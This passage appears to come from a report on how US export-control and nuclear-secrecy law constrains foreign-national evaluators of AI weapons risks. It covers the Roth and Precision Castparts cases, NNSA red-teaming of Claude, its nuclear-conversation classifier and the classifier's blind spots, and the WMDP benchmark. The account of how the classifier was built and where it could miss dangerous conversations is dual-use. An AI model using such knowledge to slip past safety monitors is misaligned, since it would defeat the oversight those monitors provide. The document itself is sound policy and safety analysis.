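On appeal, Roth argued that the data wasn't military yet because the project team planned to test the devices on a commercially available aircraft first, and he had left before anyone fitted them to any aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument because the definition of technical data includes information for design and development, so the controls apply at every stage of a project meant to produce a military item. The test rig was a defense article for the same reason.

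Congress has barred courts from reviewing what the government puts on the Munitions List, so the judges could decide only whether Roth's data and equipment fitted the definitions, not whether such drones belong on the list. An AI company in court would face the same limit. It could argue that a transcript isn't technical data about a listed agent, but it couldn't challenge the agent's listing.

The more important question was what Roth had to know to be guilty. The Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR, makes it a crime to violate the rules "willfully". Roth wanted the jury to acquit unless the government proved he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The trial judge instead told jurors they could convict only if Roth intended to do something he knew was unlawful, and not if he acted through negligence, by mistake, or in the good-faith belief that his conduct was lawful.

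The Sixth Circuit approved that instruction and held that the crime requires only "knowledge that the underlying action is unlawful". Several other appeals courts had taken a similar view, although the Eighth Circuit seemed to demand more in a 1987 case. The Sixth Circuit relied on *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about a man who sold guns without a license. The Supreme Court has required more specific knowledge for tax and banking laws, which are technical enough to catch people doing something apparently innocent. The Sixth Circuit saw no such danger in arms exports, which it thought involve only "educated parties with atypical access to proprietary military weapons, systems, and data".

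Roth also argued that he couldn't have willfully exported the Boeing information because he never opened the proposal on his laptop. The court upheld that conviction too, because a jury could reasonably infer that he knew what the file contained. Sherman had emailed Roth the marked proposal, Roth knew the Boeing information was controlled, and university officials had told him to take nothing from the project to China.

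The Fourth Circuit rejected another defendant's appeal on willfulness in 2014. The law firm McGuireWoods (2014) explains that someone can act willfully without knowing that an item is on a particular list, if they know that exporting it is illegal.

### Precision Castparts and its 46 employees

Precision Castparts, an Oregon aerospace parts maker owned by Berkshire Hathaway, bought a smaller manufacturer called Mold Masters in 2018. A compliance review after the purchase found that Mold Masters had been giving foreign employees access to military technical data without licenses.

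Export Compliance Daily's *Aerospace Parts Maker Fined $3M for Unlicensed Exports to Foreign Employees* (2024) quotes DDTC's charging letter. The company exported technical data without a license to 46 employees from Mexico, El Salvador, Honduras, Bhutan, Peru and Burundi. The data concerned tools and wax patterns for casting turbine blades, including blades for the engines of fifth-generation fighter aircraft. All 46 had permission to work in the United States, but the previous owners had not checked whether they were US persons before giving them jobs that involved technical data. The employees kept working under the same conditions after the sale. The Volkov Law Group's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations* dates the violations from July 2017 to April 2019.

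Precision Castparts reported the problem to DDTC in October 2019, and the case took another five years to settle. The U.S. Department of State (2024) announced an agreement that resolved 24 violations and would run for 36 months. The company agreed to:

- pay a civil penalty of $3 million, of which the department suspended $1 million on condition that the company spend it on approved compliance measures;
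- appoint an internal special compliance officer, subject to DDTC's approval, for at least two years;
- improve its compliance policies and training, and introduce an automated system to track exports;
- hire an outside consultant to audit its compliance and report within 12 months;
- review the classification of everything its ITAR-regulated divisions offer, and certify within 12 months that it is correct.

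DDTC counted several things against the company. The exports had continued for a long time under two owners, the internal controls were too weak to prevent them, and the data's sensitivity created a "potential for harm to U.S. national security". Mold Masters had also kept such poor records that nobody could establish the specific dates, work assignments or technical data involved. In the company's favor, it had disclosed the violations, cooperated, fixed its procedures, and agreed more than once to extend the legal deadline for bringing the case. DDTC therefore decided not to debar it from exporting defense articles.

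Nobody at Mold Masters seems to have ignored a warning, as Roth did. The managers treated permission to work in the United States as permission to see the data, an easy mistake for any employer to make.

### Penalties under the two regimes

Roth went to prison and Precision Castparts settled mostly because of willfulness. A willful violation of either the ITAR or the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but an agency can impose a civil penalty without proving willfulness.

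The maximum civil penalty under the ITAR is more than $1.2 million per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. Precision Castparts could have faced a penalty of about $29 million for 24 violations. The EAR maximum is lower, at $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, according to BIS's *Haas Automation to Pay Over $2.5 Million in Combined Civil Penalties* (2025).

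Actual penalties for deemed exports under the EAR can be much smaller. A primer on JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by law firms, describes Intevac, a California company that released controlled technology to a Russian employee. Intevac discovered the violation and applied for a license but failed to stop further releases while the application was pending. BIS still settled for $115,000, largely because the company reported itself and cooperated. An AI company in the same position would have to cut off the evaluator's access until the license arrived, even if that stopped the test.

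Recent ITAR settlements are much larger, although they also involve shipments abroad. Lexology's *GE Aerospace to pay $36m for alleged US export breaches* (2026) reports a $36 million settlement over 116 violations in six years, including the transfer of data on a military jet engine to a Chinese supplier. It was DDTC's first public settlement since 2024. In August, BAE Systems' American subsidiary agreed to pay the same amount over 104 charges, 38 of which concerned technical data exported to China, according to Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026).

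Both companies had reported themselves. Self-reporting can help show that a violation wasn't willful, according to McGuireWoods. The firm noted in 2014 that the Justice Department had a policy of not prosecuting companies that voluntarily made complete disclosures. The policy did not protect individuals, so an evaluation manager could not have relied on a company's disclosure to avoid prosecution.

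### How a company gets permission

Category XIV of the Munitions List covers toxicological agents, chemical and biological, and associated equipment. Its biological entry covers agents altered in ways the list specifies, so information about producing a pathogen's natural form usually remains under the EAR. Information required to design or produce the altered form is technical data.

The company needs a license, called a DSP-5 after its form, to show this material to a foreign employee. The requirement covers spoken, visual and written disclosures, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. If the material is classified, the company uses a different form and must also follow the government's security rules. An AI company that has never dealt in military items will probably have to register with DDTC before it can apply for a license.

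A company can use the DSP-5 for its own foreign staff. If it wants a foreign contractor to give or receive continuing help with a defense article, it usually needs a technical assistance agreement, a contract that DDTC approves in advance. The company and the contractor can then exchange technical data under the agreement without a separate license for each transfer.

Either form of approval covers only the parties, items and uses that the company described to DDTC. A license that names the Canadian evaluator doesn't cover the Indian one, and the Canadian can't pass the data to a national of another country without DDTC's written approval. A license to help build safeguards for one model may not cover a later project that uses the same transcripts for another purpose. As with a BIS license, the applicant has to describe information that a model hasn't produced yet. DDTC relies on what the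 applicant tells it, so a vague description is risky even if DDTC accepts it.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that DDTC, like BIS, can approve repeated transfers to named people for several years. One license for a permanent Canadian evaluator could therefore cover several models if the later tests stay within its terms.

DDTC's licensing office decides on applications. Many also go to the Pentagon, where the Defense Technology Security Administration leads the technical and national security review, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A US official said that applications to DDTC involving South Korea had taken an average of 39 days over three years, versus 43 days for all applications, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. DDTC denied only three of the South Korean applications, but it returned almost 28 percent without action because they were incomplete or it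 needed more information. An AI company's first application, which would cover text that doesn't exist yet, seems likely to be returned too.

In the earlier example, testers receive a model on March 1, and its release is planned for March 29. DDTC's average wait of 43 days would end on April 13, about two weeks after the planned release. That average is shorter than BIS's 62-day average for 2025, but it covers every kind of defense article, and officials may well take longer to review a request to show somebody how to alter a pathogen.

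Applications for Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom can be processed faster. Congress has set limits of 30 days for applications related to government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others. In a 2025 Federal Register rule, the State Department said one group of Australian and British applications had taken 16.6 days on average. It isn't clear that a British evaluator in San Francisco would benefit, because the department described the faster procedure as applying to parties in the three countries.

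### When one citizenship leads to a refusal

For some countries, the company is unlikely to get a license however long it waits. Section 126.1 of the ITAR sets a policy of denying exports of defense articles and services to the countries it lists. The 2013 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *ITAR Part 126* listed Iran and China, and both are still on the list.

For a transcript about a Category XIV agent, the team of five would come out like this.

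| Team member | Countries that count | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None | Nothing |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa | Canada | A license, which DDTC may grant |
| British citizen on a work visa, also Iranian | United Kingdom and Iran | A license, which DDTC's policy is to deny |
| Indian citizen on a work visa | India | A license, which DDTC may grant |
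| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | A license, which DDTC's policy is to deny |

Under the Commerce rules, BIS treats the British and Iranian evaluator as British, so the company can share production information on most listed agents with this person without a license. But DDTC also counts Iran, so this evaluator is one of the two team members to whom the company can probably never show a Category XIV transcript.

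This is awkward for the company when a conversation with a model moves from one kind of information to the other. The British-Iranian evaluator might lawfully read the first twenty pages of a transcript about a natural pathogen, but not the twenty-first, which contains the model's suggestions for altering the pathogen.

Companies can usually choose whether to report ITAR violations, but section 126.1 requires anyone who knows of a transfer to a listed country to inform DDTC immediately. This requirement would cover a file this evaluator opened in San Francisco.

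### Exemptions that might seem to help

The ITAR contain many exemptions, and four of them might seem to fit a team of foreign evaluators.

The Canadian exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations allows many unclassified defense articles and services to go to Canada without a license. The end use has to be in Canada, by a Canadian government authority or a Canadian-registered person, so the exemption is a poor fit for a Canadian who works in California. It also excludes people who are citizens of both Canada and a section 126.1 country. Even a team in Toronto could not use it for this work, because a supplement to part 126 of the Code excludes the chemical and biological agents in Category XIV and related technical data.

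The newer Australia-UK exemption is more generous. Under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, transfers within or between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States need no license if both parties qualify. The qualifying parties are US persons registered with DDTC, national government agencies of the three countries, and "Authorized Users", which are Australian and British organizations that have passed government vetting. More than 700 organizations had joined by December 2025. A British citizen employed by an AI company doesn't qualify by nationality alone, but the British government's AI testing institute should qualify as a government agency.

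However, the exemption doesn't cover every technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* excludes the chemical and biological agents in Category XIV, together with "directly related technical data and defense services". The American company would therefore need a license to send the institute a Category XIV transcript. The State Department checked three months of license requests for Australia and Britain and found that the exclusions would keep about 18 percent of them from using the exemption. Most military trade with the two countries no longer needs a license, but sharing information about altered pathogens still does. Two older exemptions, based on defense trade treaties with Australia and Britain, also exclude toxicological agents.

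Under the university-employee exemption, an American university may disclose unclassified technical data to a foreign person who is its full-time regular employee. According to the eCFR, the employee must have a permanent home in the United States throughout the employment and not be a national of a section 126.1 country. The university must also tell the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons without DDTC's approval.

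This exemption doesn't exclude Category XIV, so it could help the European academic in Bloomfield and colleagues' example, who studies evaluation reports at an American university. It covers only disclosures by the university to its own employee, so an AI company couldn't use it to send the academic a transcript directly. Perhaps the company could give the transcript to a US person at the university, who could then share it with the academic. A cautious university would ask DDTC before doing this regularly, because a company could use the arrangement to avoid licensing altogether.

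The exemption would not have protected Roth, because Dai and Nourgostar were graduate students rather than full-time regular employees, and both were citizens of listed countries.

One exemption for government work lets a company disclose technical data without a license under a contract with a US agency, if the contract provides for the export and the data does not reveal details of the design, development, production or manufacture of a defense article. Those details are what make a Category XIV transcript sensitive, so the exemption could cover a general report on a model's performance but probably not the model's answers.

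The exemption for disclosures made under a written Defense Department request or directive is more useful, because it has no such restriction on content. If the Pentagon asked the company in writing to disclose certain transcripts to its Canadian and Indian evaluators, the company could do so without a DSP-5. The exemption wouldn't cover the Chinese evaluator on a work visa or the British and Iranian one, because it excludes section 126.1 countries. It also depends on the Pentagon being willing to write the letter. In Roth's case, the Air Force contract instead barred foreign nationals from the project.

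Section 126.4, which covers transfers by or for the US government, was one of the few exemptions that still applied to listed countries in the 2013 text. It might apply if a federal agency ran the evaluation. A private company that tests its own model before a commercial release can't easily claim to be acting for the government, even if officials want to see the results.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that companies must either limit this technical data to US persons or seek DDTC's authorization. That is right for an ordinary company test, but a Pentagon directive or a university employer could remove the need for either step in some cases.

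### How far the cases apply to AI testing

Roth's conviction should not worry an evaluator who acts in good faith and has no reason to think a particular answer is controlled. Under the jury instruction the Sixth Circuit approved, a good-faith belief that the conduct is lawful defeats the charge. Roth's colleague objected to the foreign students, his contract barred them, and the university's export control officer told him the data was controlled. An evaluator who opens a new transcript has had no such warning about it.

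That protection weakens as the company learns more. If an American reviewer marks an answer as probable Category XIV data and a manager sends it to the Indian evaluator anyway, the manager is in much the same position as Roth. Leaving the file unread may not protect the manager, given what happened over the proposal on Roth's laptop. But the jury had evidence that Roth knew about the Boeing information. Knowledge would be harder to prove against a manager who forwards a batch of unread transcripts and may know only that some could be sensitive, at least until the company had found controlled information in similar batches.

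The court's reasoning also has weaknesses when applied to AI. The judges thought arms exporters couldn't commit the crime by accident because only people with unusual access to military systems could commit it. An evaluator with no such access might get technical data out of a commercial model by typing questions, which looks more like the innocent conduct the Supreme Court worried about punishing in tax and banking cases. The Sixth Circuit also treated Roth's early data as military because the project was meant to end in a military drone. A safety test isn't meant to end in a weapon, which would help the company in court but might not be decisive, because information can be necessary for producing a listed agent even if none of the testers wants to produce one.

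The Precision Castparts case is a better guide than the Roth case to what could go wrong at an AI company. DDTC didn't need to show bad intent, and the employees didn't come from hostile countries. A laboratory that hires foreign biologists, checks their visas, and gives everyone on the project the same folder permissions would repeat Mold Masters' mistake.

The main difference is that Mold Masters could have classified its data before anybody saw it. A 2024 settlement with the aerospace company RTX is closer to the problem of an unexpected model answer. According to an article on JD Supra, employees of RTX's Collins Aerospace business routinely released technical data to foreign colleagues because they misapplied the rules for deciding which items were controlled. They apparently thought they were allowed to share the data, but DDTC still treated the releases as violations. Even so, Collins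 had existing designs that a specialist could have classified correctly before anyone shared them.

An evaluator often can't determine the legal status of a model's answer before someone reads it, because that status may depend on whether its science is right. If the model proposes an alteration that wouldn't work, the text is probably not information "required" to produce anything on the Munitions List, but if the alteration would work, the text may be technical data. Someone with enough expertise has to read the answer to tell the difference. If that person is a Canadian evaluator, the release has already happened by the time she recognizes the problem.

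A prosecutor would have a weak case based on that first reading, but DDTC could still treat it as a civil violation. The company's response would matter a great deal. It could restrict the file at once, check who else had opened it, and report the release to DDTC. It should also be able to give DDTC the details that Mold Masters couldn't, since an evaluation platform can log who opened which transcript and when. If the company left the file in the shared folder and let the Indian evaluator read it the next day, it could no longer say it didn't know.

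## Nuclear tests run by government: Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

A company can't use its own scientists and outside experts to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, as it can for biology once it works out who may read what. Much of the information needed to grade the answers is classified, and no export license would let ordinary employees see it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff have tested Claude in a secure environment since 2024, and in 2025 the two organizations announced a tool that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

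### Information that may be secret from the start

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created an exception called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations defines this as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The Energy Department presumes that new information of this kind is classified until the director of its Office of Classification decides otherwise. The rules apply to anyone who generates such information, including private companies.

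Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply it to language models. Their main precedent is a 1979 case about *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a judge blocked publication. A language model can also combine scattered public facts, so Zhang and Henderson think a model that produces instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every source was public.

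The precedent is fairly weak. It doesn't bind other courts, and the government dropped the case later in 1979, so no appeals court ruled on it. The Energy Department's own procedures are hard to reconcile with the doctrine. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which doesn't have to reveal any details. A company could argue that its transcript isn't classified until one of them classifies it in writing, but because of the presumption it would be safer to secure the file and ask whether it's classified.

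Most nuclear conversations don't raise this problem. The department presumes that information about basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and civilian power reactors is unclassified, apart from technology for enriching uranium. It presumes that detailed weapon designs and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

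Communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. This requirement should protect a good-faith evaluator, but Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to infer the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article. They suggest that a court might treat an AI company the same way, especially if the company had publicly predicted that its models could become dangerous.

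The rules for Restricted Data divide a team differently from the export rules. A green-card holder can read anything controlled under the ITAR or the EAR, but access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance, even for Americans, and the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. The Energy Department gives some private organizations access permits, but under the Code of Federal Regulations these don't cover information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons.

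### Unclassified nuclear technology

The Energy Department controls unclassified nuclear technology through a regulation called Part 810. It covers technology and assistance for activities such as enriching uranium, making fuel, running reactors and reprocessing spent fuel. Giving this technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as a transfer, according to the department's *PART 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, so Part 810 has its own deemed exports. US persons are exempt, as they are under the other two regimes.

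When deciding a person's nationality, the department counts every citizenship and foreign permanent residency the person currently holds, but generally not a citizenship the person has formally renounced. BIS counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while DDTC counts renounced citizenships too.

A company can share ordinary reactor technology with nationals of many countries without advance approval and report it to the Department of Energy afterward. NNSA's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) puts the number of these generally authorized destinations at 51. For nationals of other countries, the company needs a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy. According to NNSA's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), the Secretary needs the State Department's agreement to grant one and must consult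 three other agencies.

The general authorization excludes the most sensitive technologies, including enrichment and reprocessing. These require a specific authorization whatever the person's nationality. The exclusion matters for weapons-risk evaluations because evaluators are mostly interested in these technologies. A Canadian, who needs no license for most pathogen transcripts, would still need the Secretary's approval for a controlled transcript about enrichment.

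Part 810 doesn't cover publicly available information, but the Department of Energy warns that an analysis of such information may be covered if the analysis itself isn't public. A model's answer to a hard nuclear question could easily be such an analysis.

The ITAR and the EAR still apply to some nuclear subjects. The Munitions List has a category for articles related to nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Control List includes equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and the technology for making it. If the State or Commerce Department has authorized an export, Part 810 doesn't apply to it. Working for the government doesn't remove these controls. The Department of Energy's *Compliance with U.S. Export Control Laws, Regulations and Policies* (2016) reminds the department's contractors that they must follow export control law, including the ITAR, the EAR and Part 810.

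For the team of five and an American colleague, the nuclear rules work out as follows.

| Team member | Ordinary reactor technology | Unclassified enrichment or reprocessing technology | Nuclear weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen without a clearance | No authorization | No authorization | No access |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No authorization | No authorization | No access |
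| Canadian citizen on a work visa | General authorization | Specific authorization | No access |
| British citizen on a work visa, also Iranian | Ask the department | Specific authorization | No access |
| Indian citizen on a work visa | Specific authorization | Specific authorization | No access |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Specific authorization | Specific authorization | No access |

### How the NNSA tested Claude

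The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, meaning its experts tried to get the model to give dangerous answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

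Putting the model in a government environment solved the basic legal problem. Officials with clearances could ask questions based on classified knowledge and judge the answers without having to send either the questions or the answers to Anthropic's offices.

After about a year, the two sides began work on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the process in some detail:

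1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using example prompts from the NNSA, they generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
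4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts also solved a privacy problem, because Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' conversations. The NNSA saw the prompts and the scores. Anthropic saw the list of indicators, the examples and the feedback, but didn't need the classified knowledge behind the list.

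### The accuracy figures

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts harmless, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that roughly 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful, since every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless, which is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts would have about a 9 percent chance of getting all 80 right.

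False alarms matter more in real use, where almost every nuclear conversation is harmless. Suppose Claude has 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, and in 100 of them the user wants help with a weapon. If the classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 95 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about current events during a period of news about the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, although Anthropic doesn't give error rates for real traffic.

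The NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples and checked the labels, so a high score shows only that the classifier agrees with the NNSA. If the agency left something off its list, the test would probably miss it too. The classifier only detects worrying conversations, so its score doesn't show whether Claude could help someone build a weapon. The classified red-teaming was meant to test that. Anthropic published the classifier's scores in its account of the project, but not the red team's findings.

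### Government testing since then

Anthropic planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other AI companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It has also worked with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both organizations access to its systems at several stages of development. Continuing access makes it easier to find a problem before a model is released.

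In August 2026, the Trump administration finalized voluntary federal tests of the most advanced American AI models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability and that the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about them. OpenAI and Google reportedly received invitations too. A White House official didn't immediately explain how the government would score the tests or report the results. The administration had still not released the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

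That month, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before the British institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If the companies comply, British government testers will have to wait for the US review, even if export law would allow them to test the models sooner.

### What company staff can and can't do

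The arrangement with the NNSA keeps the most sensitive information inside the government and gives the company less sensitive material that it can use. It doesn't exempt anyone from the rules, but in principle the Canadian, Indian and Chinese members of the team could all help build the classifier, write artificial prompts and investigate false alarms without learning any weapon design information.

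The company would still have to check what it received, because an unclassified list can contain technology that Part 810 or the EAR control. Anthropic says that its team could see the list, but not whether any of those people were foreign nationals. A company in the same position should ask the NNSA to confirm in writing which nationalities may read the material. The ITAR exemption for government contracts wouldn't solve the problem if the list contained design details.

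The Department of Energy also reviews foreign nationals' access to its unclassified information and programs. Routine tasks such as scheduling calls may fall outside that review. The Canadian could therefore arrange a meeting with a national laboratory but might need the department's approval to join the technical discussion.

Neither the foreign staff nor their uncleared American colleagues can see the classified questions, the model's answers to them, or the reasons an answer was dangerous. Suppose the NNSA tells the company that a new model did badly in one broad area. The engineers can make the model refuse more questions in that area, but they can't tell which answers caused the problem. They may block questions from nuclear engineering students and still miss the dangerous one.

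Officials can't always help with informal advice. The Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether suspected Restricted Data in open literature is classified or accurate. If a model repeats a claim from a public website, a cleared official who recognizes it may have to decline to comment.

The arrangement also doesn't control the model's answers to everybody else. An employee could see a detailed answer about weapon design during an ordinary test, or while reviewing a conversation that the classifier flagged. The better the classifier works, the more likely its reviewers are to read something they shouldn't. A company needs a plan for employees to stop reading when this happens, restrict the file, and contact the Energy Department's Office of Classification, which aims to answer questions about its policies within 60 days.

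### Speed, repeatability and outside checks

The most obvious drawback is delay. Anthropic announced the classifier 16 months after the NNSA started testing. The pilot also lagged behind the company's releases, and the NNSA was still scheduled to be testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet months after its June 2024 launch. A company with only a few weeks for testing couldn't wait that long. Later tests may be quicker now that the NNSA has done this once, and in October 2024 the White House told the agency to develop rapid, systematic tests, including classified ones.

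Repeating a test is also harder. Anthropic can rerun its artificial prompts whenever it changes the classifier, but it needs the NNSA's staff, equipment and cooperation to rerun the classified questions on the next model. If the NNSA changes its questions, Anthropic may be unable to tell whether a better result means a safer model or an easier test.

Outsiders can check even less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues generally that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs just because they trust an institution. Secrecy makes outside checks difficult for nuclear tests, but the NNSA could still publish the model version, test dates, number of tasks and overall conclusion. A second cleared team, perhaps at a national laboratory that hadn't worked on the classifier, could repeat a sample of the tests. Zhang and Henderson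 also want a clear process for smaller developers, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for everyone.

Anthropic thinks the partnership could be a model for other areas of national security, but the case is weaker for biology. The government holds much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapons, and the law already keeps that knowledge from nearly everyone at the company. Most information about pathogens, by contrast, isn't classified. A government-run biology test could be useful for answers about agents altered for military use, but for ordinary pathogens it would exclude foreign experts who can already lawfully read most of the transcripts.

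## A test built from published information: the WMDP benchmark

A company can avoid many of these problems by writing a test that contains no controlled information, so that everyone on the team can read it. Researchers tried this in 2024 with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that anyone can download. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) explains that AI companies keep most of their tests private, which makes it hard for other researchers to study weapons risks.

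The WMDP paper lists authors from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and 22 other organizations, including universities in Australia, India, Israel and Japan. They had their own reasons to think about export rules, because if a draft question had contained controlled information, emailing it to one of those universities would have been an ordinary export.

### How the authors chose the questions

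Li and colleagues first worked out how a model might help with an attack in each field, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know along the way. They divided knowledge into three levels. General science, such as college biology, is harmless, and they wanted models to keep it. Instructions for a weapon are too dangerous to publish. WMDP covers the expert knowledge in between, which they describe as precursors, neighbors or components of the dangerous material. For instance, a cyberweapon has several parts, so a question can test whether a model understands one part without describing a working weapon.

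The authors then looked for anything too sensitive to release:

1. Subject experts flagged questions that worried them, and the authors dropped every flagged question.
2. Most of the worries concerned biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those fields.
3. With help from outside lawyers, the authors assessed whether publication would comply with the ITAR and the EAR.

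| Field | Questions | Two extra expert checks | GPT-4's score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Yes | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | No | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | Yes | 64.7% |

Guessing would score 25 percent.

Li and colleagues describe the legal review in one sentence, without explaining which exclusions they relied on or how many questions the review removed. A private legal opinion also doesn't bind BIS or DDTC. An earlier version of the benchmark had 4,157 questions, 489 more than the current one. Anyone who downloaded the longer version could keep it, so a team that publishes its test has to find any sensitive questions before release.

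### What the scores mean

A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together. It may also have memorized the answers, because many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. The test doesn't show whether a model would give a user useful help at the right moment during an attack. Li and colleagues also deliberately left out some information about how an attacker might release a pandemic pathogen.

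The WMDP paper uses a private set of more sensitive questions to check that the public ones measure something relevant. Unlearning, a technique meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, also removed knowledge that the private set tested. The paper takes this as a sign that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same technique cut one model's score on ordinary virology questions from 57.2 to 22.3 percent, slightly worse than guessing, and a model that has forgotten virology will do badly on almost any question about dangerous viruses. A company that validated a public test this way would have to check who on its team could read the private questions.

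GPT-4 already scored 82.2 percent in biology, which leaves little room to tell today's models apart. In newer tests, models have to work out why an experiment failed, a skill that is harder to learn from papers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a leading model that scored 43.8 percent on troubleshooting questions, compared with 22.1 percent for experts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes 300 questions, developed by Meta with outside experts, about laboratory work on high-risk bacteria, viruses and toxins. Some of them test tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work.

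The newer tests still use proxies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a model's results on the Virology Capabilities Test. That test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it doesn't measure whether a model could guide someone through a whole attack. The evaluators also left out 172 of its 279 questions because they require images.

A model with internet access can also look up the answers to a test built from public sources. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test on laboratory protocols in which the evaluators had to block certain websites for this reason. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using knowledge that experts have never written down, but then they can't rely on the legal exclusions for public information.

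### When a test counts as public

The EAR's exclusion for published information, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, expressly covers information posted on a public website, so it covers the WMDP questions and their answer key.

The exclusion also covers a draft dataset sent to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organizers, if the author intends the information to become public once the work is accepted. That helps an international team write a benchmark together. It helps less with questions that have yet to be screened for sensitive information, because the team may never have intended to publish the ones that are too sensitive. It would be safer for a US person to screen the drafts before foreign colleagues see them. Cyber teams also have to check for encryption software, which stays under the EAR even when published unless it meets extra conditions.

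Section 734.7 doesn't require the government's approval before publication, so a company could make it lawful to show its Chinese evaluator an unclassified document about a listed pathogen by posting the document publicly online. No responsible safety team would do that, and the separate ban on supporting biological weapons work has no exception for published information.

The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower. The copy of the definition at CustomsMobile lists newsstands, libraries and second-class mail, but not websites. It covers public release in any form only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* nevertheless includes websites that anyone can open. That seems sensible for material that somebody else has lawfully published, but a company shouldn't assume that uploading its own technical data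 puts it in the public domain. It was therefore wise to remove sensitive questions from WMDP before release instead of counting on publication to make them lawful.

An AI company that plans to publish its results may be able to use the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research, but only universities can use the ITAR's. According to the University of Mississippi, even a university's research no longer counts as fundamental if the researchers accept limits on publishing it, or if the US government funds it and imposes specific controls on access to the results. A professor who signs a confidentiality agreement to test an unreleased model may therefore be no more able to use the exclusions than the company's own staff.

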